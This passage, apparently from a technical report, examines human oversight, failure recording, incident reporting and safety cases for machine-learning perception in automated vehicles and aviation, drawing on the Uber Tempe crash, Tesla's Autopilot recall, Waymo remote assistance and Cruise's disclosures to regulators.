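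Fleet totals can also hide a local problem. Suppose one airport, with 300 of those landings, repaints its runway and the disagreement rate there rises tenfold. The airport's monthly count goes from about 0.6 to 6, but the fleet's total rises only from 60 to about 65. Analysts therefore must check each airport, camera type and software version separately, which brings back the false-alarm problem. If each airport has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the warning threshold by chance each month, checking 100 airports produces about one false warning a month. A warning still narrows the search, because people can label the images from one airport far more quickly than a random sample large enough to reveal the change.

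## What a human supervisor can and cannot catch

Many designs rely on a person to catch errors that tests and runtime monitors miss. The flight crew does this in Boeing's experimental taxiing system, and the driver does it in a car with supervised driver assistance. How much protection a person adds depends on what they have to do and how much time they have.

### Four roles for a person

| Role | What the person must notice | What they must understand | What they must do | Time available |
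|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action, like a pilot offered a new cruising altitude | A wrong proposal | The situation, well enough to judge the proposal independently | Accept or reject it | Often as long as they need |
| Supervising with power to override, like a safety driver in a test car | A hazard, and the system's failure to respond to it | What the system is about to do | Brake, steer or switch the system off | Often two or three seconds |
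| Taking over on request, like the fallback user of a Level 3 car | The alert | The traffic around the car | Resume driving | Usually at least ten seconds |
| Advising remotely, like a robotaxi company's support staff | The relevant detail in the camera images | The question and the local traffic rules | Answer, or suggest a path | Several seconds, if the vehicle stays safe meanwhile |

A person who approves each action has the most control, because nothing happens until they agree. But after hundreds of correct proposals, they may agree out of habit. Displaying the system's confidence could prompt them to look harder, but only if the confidence drops when the system is wrong. A warning light driven by the runway detector's input monitor would have stayed off for four errors out of five.

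Supervision is harder when the system acts unless the supervisor overrides it, because the supervisor may get no warning. In an invented example, a car travelling at 50 km/h normally starts braking 30 metres from a pedestrian. If the system fails to brake, a driver who has waited for it to do so and then takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 21 metres before braking. The car needs 12 metres to stop and has 9 left, so it hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. To be safe, the driver has to brake before the system normally would, which means intervening in many situations that the system would have handled.

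A fallback user only has to respond to an alert. Under UN Regulation No. 157, on lane-keeping systems, the user normally has at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in that time. People can put their hands on the wheel much sooner than they can work out which lane is free and how fast a lorry behind is approaching, so a quick takeover may still be a bad one. The alert also depends on the system detecting that the user needs to take over. If a network misses a pedestrian and no monitor detects the error, the user gets no alert.

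Accidents show how supervision fails but not how often. An authority could estimate the rate by staging failures in a simulator. By the zero-failure rule, about 300 staged failures without a miss would show that supervisors miss no more than one in 100. The participants would also have to be as bored as real supervisors, which is hard to arrange if the simulator stages a failure every few minutes.

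### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with an automated driving system that Uber was developing, and one operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

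| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
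| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded them each time it changed the object's class. It therefore kept treating a woman crossing the road as a stationary object or as traffic in the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

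By the time the system detected an emergency, the car could no longer stop in time under the limits Uber had set. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. At the speed the car was travelling, those limits meant it had to start braking a little over two seconds before reaching an obstacle.

The system then suppressed braking for another second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system still didn't brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would only make one less severe.

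Volvo's own emergency braking was off too. Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with the automated driving system, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking on and the driver taking no action. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

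This left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Uber told operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent. This operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards the phone. One of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds.

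Given the car's speed and the road's grip, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react must notice the hazard about 2.6 seconds before impact to stop completely. The operator was looking down from 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken manual control 3 seconds after the system signalled that it was disengaging. This was only one response, but it illustrates how much easier it is to respond to an alert than to keep watch without one.

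The NTSB calls the Uber operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying close attention to a system because it usually works. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut its operators from two per car to one, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had video of its operators at work but rarely checked the footage. The NTSB found that this weak oversight contributed to the distraction, and that removing the second operator had taken away a safeguard.

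The time the supervisor spent looking down also roughly limits how much protection she could have provided on that trip. If short failures had occurred at random moments, about a third would have begun while she was looking down. Even if she had caught all the others, about a third of the accidents would still have happened.

After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking available. It changed the ADS to keep an object's history when the object's class changed, and to brake hard even if that would only make a collision less severe. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. If that is right, the software change would have protected the woman even if the operator had still been looking at the phone.

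### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance system, combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The US regulator NHTSA spent two years investigating about 1,000 crashes in which drivers were using Autopilot. It found that the system gave drivers a false sense of security and was easy to misuse, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.

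On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla's description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA, was that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". This description treats predictable inattention as a defect in the car as well as a mistake by the driver. Tesla's remedy was a software update intended to improve those controls and keep drivers engaged.

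NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough. In spring 2024 it opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy works, and sent Tesla *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Updated vehicles had already been in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When NHTSA tested the cars with the camera covered, it found no difference before and after the update in when the warnings that tell inattentive drivers to pay attention began. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and the driver could easily reverse it.

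The 20 crashes alone don't show that the update failed, because even a good remedy would not prevent every crash among two million cars. The test of the warnings is better evidence because it compares the same function before and after the update, although only with the camera covered.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts installations and does not show whether the remedy is adequate, which is the subject of the query. Judging adequacy would require comparing how often drivers looked away or crashed, per mile driven with Autopilot on, before and after the update.

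### Advice from a remote centre

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, but people in a control centre can give its automated driving system information or advice while the system continues to drive. This is called remote assistance. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it.

Driverless-vehicle companies give their remote staff different powers. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, said that its staff only make suggestions, which the software follows only if it can do so safely. If nobody responds, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. May Mobility's staff can approve a choice that takes the vehicle outside its usual driving behaviour, which is closer to approving each action. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J.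 Markey.

Waymo's software sends a request to a human agent when it encounters an ambiguous situation. The agent might check whether a passenger has left something in the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving while it waits, and Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026). The article argues from Waymo's ratio that the software handles the vast majority of situations by itself. Nobody can watch 43 cars at once, so the agents can't be supervising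 continuously, but the ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help.

If each of the 3,000 cars sent one request an hour and each request took 30 seconds, 25 agents would be busy on average, and 70 would be plenty. If bad weather raised the rate to four an hour, the work would need 100 agents, and with only 70, cars would have to wait. These rates are invented because all seven companies refused to disclose the real ones. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it can call in more staff or reduce the number of cars available when its staff are too busy.

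Markey's office also criticises the delay in the connection. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. May Mobility reports 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Motional reports 300 from the car to the agent and 80 in the other direction. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres.

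Delays of this size matter much less for advice, because an agent already needs several seconds to study the images and answer. A car at 30 mph travels 67 metres in five seconds, so its software must avoid collisions without remote help, however fast the connection is. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, the remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reports. The student had minor injuries.

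A wrong answer from a human supervisor is a more serious problem than a slow one. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

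All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The software may be able to reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but if it needs a person to tell it whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. The agent was in the United States, the weather was clear and the car had already stopped, so overseas staffing, poor light and a moving car do not explain the mistake.

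Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash record provides some evidence on this, because its cars had remote assistance during the miles the record covers. It provides less evidence about what would happen if Waymo gave each assistant many more cars or changed what assistants may decide.

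Waymo declined to give Markey details of any incidents in which remote assistance had played a part, calling the information confidential. It says it measures how often agents are correct and how long they take, retrains them every six months, and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. Measuring speed could encourage hasty answers unless correctness counts for much more.

No federal standard covers the work of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles, and their hours vary by company. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours a shift at their stations. Senator Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

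### What the rules ask of human oversight

EASA's concept paper has a chapter on human factors that covers explanations during operation, teamwork between people and AI, interface design, user errors and system failures. Applicants have to decide when an explanation will reach the user, based on how urgent the situation is. A pilot seconds from touchdown can act on a warning to abandon the landing, but has no time to study a picture of which pixels influenced the runway detector. The same picture could help an engineer after the flight.

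For cars, the draft of UN Regulation No. 185 set out how a system can tell that a user is ready to drive. One test was whether the user had looked at the part of the scene that matters for driving. A proposal from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), divides this into zones such as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. The user might need to have looked at one zone or several, depending on the system and the situation. A formal amendment from May, also listed there, keeps the test with a small change of wording.

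A camera can run this test automatically, which makes it practical. But a driver can look at a mirror without noticing the motorcycle in it, so the test is better at identifying drivers who are not ready than at confirming that a driver is ready.

A British proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let one class of automated feature hand control to a fallback user when someone such as a police officer gives instructions, for example to pull over or avoid a particular road. The user may be better than the software at interpreting a hand signal, but needs time to look up and find the officer.

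Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Like the Act's other high-risk requirements, the article applies to vehicles only through sector laws. From 2 December 2027, it will apply directly to some other systems, such as AI safety components used to manage road traffic.

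Awareness of over-reliance is a weak safeguard on its own, because a supervisor can know the risk and still stop watching after months without a failure. Uber later used real-time attention monitoring, which addresses the problem more directly.

### Who takes the blame

Critics of human oversight argue that a supervisor may do little except take the blame. A company gives someone the job of catching rare failures, which people do badly. After an accident, that person is the last one who could have acted, so the company can call it human error and leave the design alone. Prosecutors brought no criminal case against Uber over the Tempe crash, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

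The NTSB held both the operator and Uber responsible, which fits the evidence better than blaming either alone. The operator was watching a television show when her job was to watch the road, but Uber had suppressed the braking, removed the second operator and left the recordings unchecked.

Defenders of human supervision reply that these problems come from bad design. A person can be a real safeguard if they have a clear task and the authority and time to carry it out, and if the vehicle stays safe when they don't respond. Aurora says its lorries meet the last condition. An investigator can test whether a supervisor is a real safeguard by asking whether an alert, trained person with the same information could have prevented the accident. If not, the safety assessment should not count the supervisor as a safeguard. The law can also place responsibility on whoever has control, as Britain's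 Automated Vehicles Act does.

The school bus incident is hard to reconcile with this reply. The car had already stopped, and the agent had a clear question and the authority to answer it, but still gave the wrong answer. Good working conditions should make such mistakes rarer, but a developer still has to measure how often they happen and design for them. For example, the developer could require two agents to agree before a car passes a school bus, although both might misread the same unclear image.

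## Recording and reporting failures

When a learned detector fails, an investigator has to find out what it received, what it produced, and what the rest of the system and any people did next. In the school bus incident in Austin, a remote agent gave the car's software a wrong answer. Without a record of that exchange, investigators could easily have mistaken the incident for an error by the car's perception software.

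### What a recorder needs to keep

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether the sensors could see the object | A child is plainly visible in the camera image |
| Output | Whether the network missed, misplaced or mislabelled it | The detector reports an empty road |
| Confidence | Whether the system had any sign of doubt | The score for "pedestrian" was just below the limit |
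| Model version | Which network to test, and which other vehicles share it | The fault appears only in the latest release |
| Monitor state | Whether an alarm sounded and the fallback responded | The monitor accepted the image |
| Human actions | What a person saw, was asked and did | The driver braked before any alert |

For a frozen model, the input and the exact version matter most. With both, an investigator can run the recorded images through the model again and calculate confidence scores and internal values that nobody stored. If the new output differs from the recorded output, either the recording is incomplete or the vehicle's computer behaved differently.

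To reproduce a failure, engineers need the original pixels, because compression alters them slightly and may make a borderline error disappear. They may also need several seconds of earlier data. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from its tracking history, so a single image could not have reproduced the failure.

Keeping all this takes a lot of storage. A two-megapixel camera that takes 10 colour images a second produces about 60 megabytes a second before compression, or 5.4 terabytes in 25 hours.

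### Flight recorders and driving recorders

An airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements, such as altitude, speed, control positions and autopilot modes. US rules list 88 parameters for many modern airliners. A separate recorder keeps the last two hours of cockpit sound on many older aircraft, and the last 25 hours on newer large ones in Europe. A typical modern data recorder stores 1,024 twelve-bit values a second, or about 140 megabytes in 25 hours. The camera in the example above would produce that much data in less than three seconds.

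After a bad landing guided by a runway detector, these recorders would show where the aircraft went, what the autopilot was doing and what the pilots said. The mandatory parameters do not include the camera image, the network's bounding box around the runway or its confidence score. Investigators would know that the aircraft touched down beside the runway, but might never learn whether the network located the runway incorrectly or a later calculation went wrong. In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to provide recordings for safety monitoring and accident investigation, so a developer who follows it would have to record some of this missing data.

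The UN rules for automated driving require a dedicated recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to Sidley, the draft global regulation requires the DSSAD to store safety-related data about the automated driving system's performance and protect the data from manipulation. Investigators must be able to retrieve the data in a standard format through an electronic interface, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret it.

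Government experts were still settling what the DSSAD should record in the months before the vote. A February 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026), covered the "detected objects" entry and the precision of the data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a May proposal would make camera images mandatory and set the recording interval from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it.

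Recording images alongside the list of detected objects can show what the system missed, such as a pedestrian who appears in an image but not on the list. But if the list combines the results of all the sensors, it can hide a network's mistake, because a pedestrian whom the camera network missed and the radar found would appear on it as a normal detection. Seven seconds of recording would have covered the whole detection history in Tempe, where the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

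The DSSAD also leaves out some human actions. In October 2026 the United Kingdom gave the drafting group a long list of defects in the adopted texts, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. One defect is that the rules do not provide for recording when someone outside the vehicle disables its automated driving (remote termination).

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles recommends storage for 2,500 timestamped entries, to cover six months of use. That is about 14 entries a day, which may suit a private car that parks itself but could be too few for a robotaxi that works all day. The regulation also defines an identification number for the software relevant to approval. The UN's rules on software updates require such a number to change only if the update needs a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same number could therefore run differently trained networks, and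 an investigator would need the manufacturer's version records to tell them apart.

### Who has to report, and by when

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 376/2014 (aviation) | Listed events that may pose a significant safety risk | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 hours for the organisation | The employer, then the aviation authority | Summaries without names | Strong, except for wilful or grossly careless acts |
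| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anything the reporter considers a safety problem | Voluntary; 10 days to qualify for a waiver of penalties | NASA | Individual reports without names | Strong, except for accidents, crimes and deliberate acts |
| NHTSA Standing General Order | Certain crashes with automated driving or Level 2 assistance in use | 5 days for serious crashes; the 15th of the next month for lesser damage in automated driving | NHTSA | Individual reports, with some fields withheld | None for the company |
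| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (driverless vehicles) | Critical occurrences; faults the manufacturer must remedy; other listed events | Without delay; one month; yearly | Approval authorities; also market surveillance authorities and the Commission for the first two | Reports go to authorities only | Duty falls on the manufacturer |
| UN Regulation 185 | Safety-relevant occurrences, with thresholds for critical ones | None running yet, as it is not in force | Authorities | Confidentiality rules under discussion | Duty falls on the manufacturer |
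| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority | Reports go to authorities only | Duty falls on the provider |

The two 72-hour periods in European aviation run one after the other, so an authority may not hear of an event until six days after the pilot noticed it. If the organisation finds a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the pilot's report and should normally send final results within three months.

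The June 2025 version of NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes in which automated driving was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under the EU's driverless-vehicle regulation, a crash is covered only if the system was engaged "at the time of a collision event". For a Level 3 car, that wording would mean a crash could go unreported if the system handed over control a second before impact. This matters less for the vehicles the regulation covers, because those with a manual mode may change modes only when stationary.

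The EU regulation also covers near misses, which the American order does not. It counts a collision as critical if someone needs medical assistance, an airbag deploys or damage exceeds a threshold. Its definition of a non-critical occurrence includes emergency manoeuvres that prevent a collision, and interactions with a remote operator. The European Commission did not change these reporting rules when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

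Article 73 of the AI Act will rarely apply to transport equipment, because the sector laws only have to take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. From 2 December 2027, the article can apply to a machine-learning system that controls traffic lights. If that system and a robotaxi both contributed to a fatal crash, the two companies would report under different laws, to different authorities and by different deadlines.

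Regulation 185 could take effect in January 2027, but the guidance on how to apply it is less advanced. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a draft from May 2026 contains reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, but the forum may not adopt the guidance until March. The British list of problems includes a definition of "critical occurrence" that contradicts itself, templates that classify damage differently, and missing rows, so two manufacturers could fill in such forms honestly and still produce reports that nobody can combine.

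### Why pilots report their own mistakes

A near miss leaves no wreckage to investigate, so it may go unrecorded unless someone reports it. If a crew almost lines up with a taxiway instead of the runway but corrects in time, the two pilots may be the only people who know, and they have good reason not to report it if they could lose their licences.

The US system removes much of that reason. A pilot reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes the names before it publishes the report. If the FAA learns of the event another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within 10 days, acted inadvertently and has had no violation in the past five years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) credits this kind of limited immunity with encouraging voluntary reports, though it names the NTSB as the agency in charge.

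The protection does not cover accidents, so pilots gain most by reporting errors that hurt nobody. This helps explain why the system collects so many near misses. Because people choose what to report, the number of reports does not measure how often something happens. A sudden rise in reports about one airport is a good reason to investigate it, but the cause might be a newsletter that reminded pilots to report.

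European law protects people who report failures. An employer may not penalise someone for what a report reveals, and a government may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that it learned of only from the report. These protections do not cover deliberate acts or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and criminal law still applies.

### Whether competing carmakers could do the same

Sharing information between competitors was part of the reporting system's purpose from the beginning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The FAA and NASA set up the reporting system soon afterwards.

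A driverless car has no pilot to report a near miss, but its sensors may have recorded everything. The information therefore belongs to a company, and immunity is harder to justify for a company than for a person. A pilot who reports an error reveals something nobody else could have found, whereas a company may already have a legal duty to fix the fault it reports, and immunity could let it avoid the cost of selling a defective product.

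Carmakers also have more to lose by sharing. A recording of a rare situation that the software handled badly is valuable training data, and competitors could learn from a list of near misses where a system is weak. Airlines mostly fly the same few types of aircraft, so a warning from one is directly useful to another, but two robotaxi companies with different sensors and neural networks may not have the same faults.

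Even so, American carmakers already pool some safety data. Since 2018 NHTSA and competing manufacturers have worked through a partnership called PARTS, in which the non-profit MITRE combines their data and publishes results that do not identify individual companies. Its work shows, for example, that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes. This suggests that a neutral body can overcome worries about competition. But the companies were sharing good news about a mature technology, and persuading them to share near misses involving their newest systems would be harder.

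Protection for individuals would be easier to copy. Safety drivers, remote agents and engineers all see things that a crash report omits. Waymo withdraws a remote agent's certification immediately after a mistake, which protects passengers but discourages agents from admitting errors that nobody else has noticed. Under US law, whistleblowers who expose their employer's vehicle safety violations receive a share of large penalties, but this does not help agents who want to report their own mistakes.

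### What Cruise told the regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent later examined the car's data and found two errors. The software had classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The software had also lost track of the woman, although a side camera showed her legs while she was under the car.

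Cruise staff met NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct. The staff planned to show the video without explaining it. Quinn Emanuel concluded that they had tried to play the whole video, but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. It also found that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. The DMV said the video it saw ended at the car's first stop.

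| Authority | What Cruise left out | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Staff did not mention the dragging; the DMV received the full video on 13 October | Suspension of driverless permits, October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | The dragging, for about two weeks | $112,500 penalty, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | The dragging, in two written reports under the Standing General Order | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting, September 2024 |
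| US Department of Justice | The same omission from a report to NHTSA | $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 |

In a report published in January 2024, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with the Department of Justice, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. This admission is stronger evidence about the written reports than Quinn Emanuel's review, which Cruise paid for.

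The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for Cruise, which was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. Losing its permits did far more damage. The company halted operations nationwide within days, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The car had recorded what happened, and the failure came when people decided what to pass on. An authority could reduce that discretion by requiring the recording along with the written report. The recording would have to run long enough, because if a car stops, waits and then moves off, the worst harm may come more than seven seconds after the first impact. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom has asked the UN drafting group to settle what a car must record and report after a fallback stop.

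### No box for a machine-learning error

Even a complete and honest report might not have revealed that perception software was at fault. On NHTSA's form, companies describe the road, the weather, each vehicle's movements, what the car hit and how badly anyone was hurt. They also give the software version, state whether the car was within its ODD, and write an account of what happened. These last three items are the most useful for tracing an ML error, but they are also the ones companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

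Current reporting forms do not appear to have a standard field for an error by a learned component. Aviation's usual categories include one for system or component failures, which also covers software errors. But a runway detector that is allowed to miss one image in 200 has not failed in that sense when it misses one, so a careful reporter might leave the category blank. The EU's driverless-vehicle regulation lists "false/missed detection" as an example of a hazard without a system fault, but it classifies occurrences by injury, damage and effect on safety. A report under the AI Act would show that an AI system was involved, but not what kind of mistake it made.

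A few extra questions would fill much of this gap:

- Was the object visible in the recorded sensor data?
- Did the system miss it, mislabel it, misplace it or lose track of it?
- What confidence did the system report, and did a monitor raise an alarm?
- Which trained model was running?

For the Cruise crash, the answers would have been that the woman was visible and that the software lost track of her. An analyst could then search for every other report of a lost track, including those where nobody was hurt. The second question depends on the system having a separate list of objects, so a company may be unable to answer it for an end-to-end network.

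### Why raw counts mislead

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds 537 matching crashes with automated driving systems in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them with property damage and no injury. The count rose by 90 per cent, but the crash rate per mile rose only if the cars' mileage grew by less than that, and NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not collect mileage. The two years are also not quite comparable, because NHTSA changed the order during 2025 so that minor damage below $1,000 no longer counts.

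*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the order works well for noticing incidents but was not designed for comparing companies. Early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports can describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they can find out. A robotaxi operator inspects its own cars and can review sensor data after every bump. A carmaker whose customers use driver assistance may hear about a crash only if the car transmits data or the owner complains. If each has 100 crashes, and the operator detects 95 while the carmaker detects 40, the carmaker appears more than twice as safe.

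Dividing by miles helps but is not enough, as these invented figures for two companies show.

| | City miles | City crashes | Motorway miles | Motorway crashes | Crashes per million miles overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 million | 360 | 10 million | 10 | 3.7 |
| Company B | 20 million | 100 | 80 million | 120 | 2.2 |

Company B looks safer overall only because it drives a larger share of its miles on the motorway, where crashes are rarer. Its crash rate per million miles is higher than the other company's both in the city (5 against 4) and on the motorway (1.5 against 1). *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, by the British transport research company TRL, therefore calls for methods that account for whatever affects a vehicle's exposure to risk, and for guidance so that all manufacturers present their data the same way.

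Uneven detection needs a separate remedy, such as checking company reports against a second source. Suppose a company reports 80 crashes in a city, the police record 50 involving its cars, and 40 appear on both lists. The company found 40 of the 50 crashes the police recorded, or 80 per cent. If it found the same share of all crashes, the true total is about 100. This estimate is probably too low, because serious crashes tend to appear on both lists and minor ones on neither. An authority can also limit comparisons between companies to events that are hard to miss, such as airbag deployments, but this leaves far fewer events to count.

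Deaths are too rare for this to help. The European Commission's regulation suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible target for a new automated driving system. At that rate, a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each operating 3,000 hours a year, would average about one death every two years.

The Commission has proposed adding leading indicators, which measure risky situations that come before crashes, to the UN rules. In October 2026 it told the drafting group about tests on recordings of American drivers that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that an analyst using the distance would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal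 driving about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes the assessment of automated vehicles in use as still conceptual. It presents CERTAIN, an EU-funded project developing a monitoring and reporting system.

The tests also used human drivers, and a distance that is dangerous for a person may be safe for a machine. The EU regulation assumes that an automated system begins emergency braking in 0.1 seconds and that a human driver takes 1.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds and 21 metres in 1.5 seconds. Regulators would have to set new limits for automated cars, using data on crashes and near misses from automated fleets. They would also have to watch for manufacturers that improve their scores by making their cars leave longer gaps while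 the networks still miss the same pedestrians.

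## Safety cases and independent audit

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer applying for approval uses it to bring together data records, test results, figures for the runtime monitor and perhaps some proofs, since none of these alone shows that the system is safe enough.

The argument in a safety case starts from a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians in its path". The developer explains why that claim follows from narrower ones, and supports the narrowest with evidence such as test results. The developer also writes down any assumptions and the context, especially the operational design domain (ODD). Many engineers draw the result as a tree, using a notation that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

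### A small safety case for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a robotaxi drives in a town at up to 50 km/h and relies on one camera network to find pedestrians. An "encounter" is any occasion when a pedestrian is in the car's path and visible from at least 30 metres away. A separate argument must cover pedestrians who step out at closer range. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Claim | Support |
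|---|---|---|
| Top | Within the ODD, the detector causes the car to hit a pedestrian in at most 1 encounter in 10,000 | Claims 1 to 4 |
| 1 | The car stops in time if the detector reports the pedestrian 30 metres ahead | 200 stops on a test track, the longest taking 22 metres on a wet road |
| 2 | The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 at that distance | 30,000 recorded encounters without a miss |
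| 3 | The recordings represent the ODD | Counts of encounters by lighting, weather and type of street, compared with the fleet's driving |
| 4 | The car runs the network that the developer tested | Matching version numbers and a repeat test on the car's computer |

Claim 1 is fairly well supported. Two hundred stops is a small sample, but engineers understand braking and the car has 8 metres to spare. Claim 4 is easy to check. A reviewer could dispute the categories in claim 3, since the developer may have omitted an important one.

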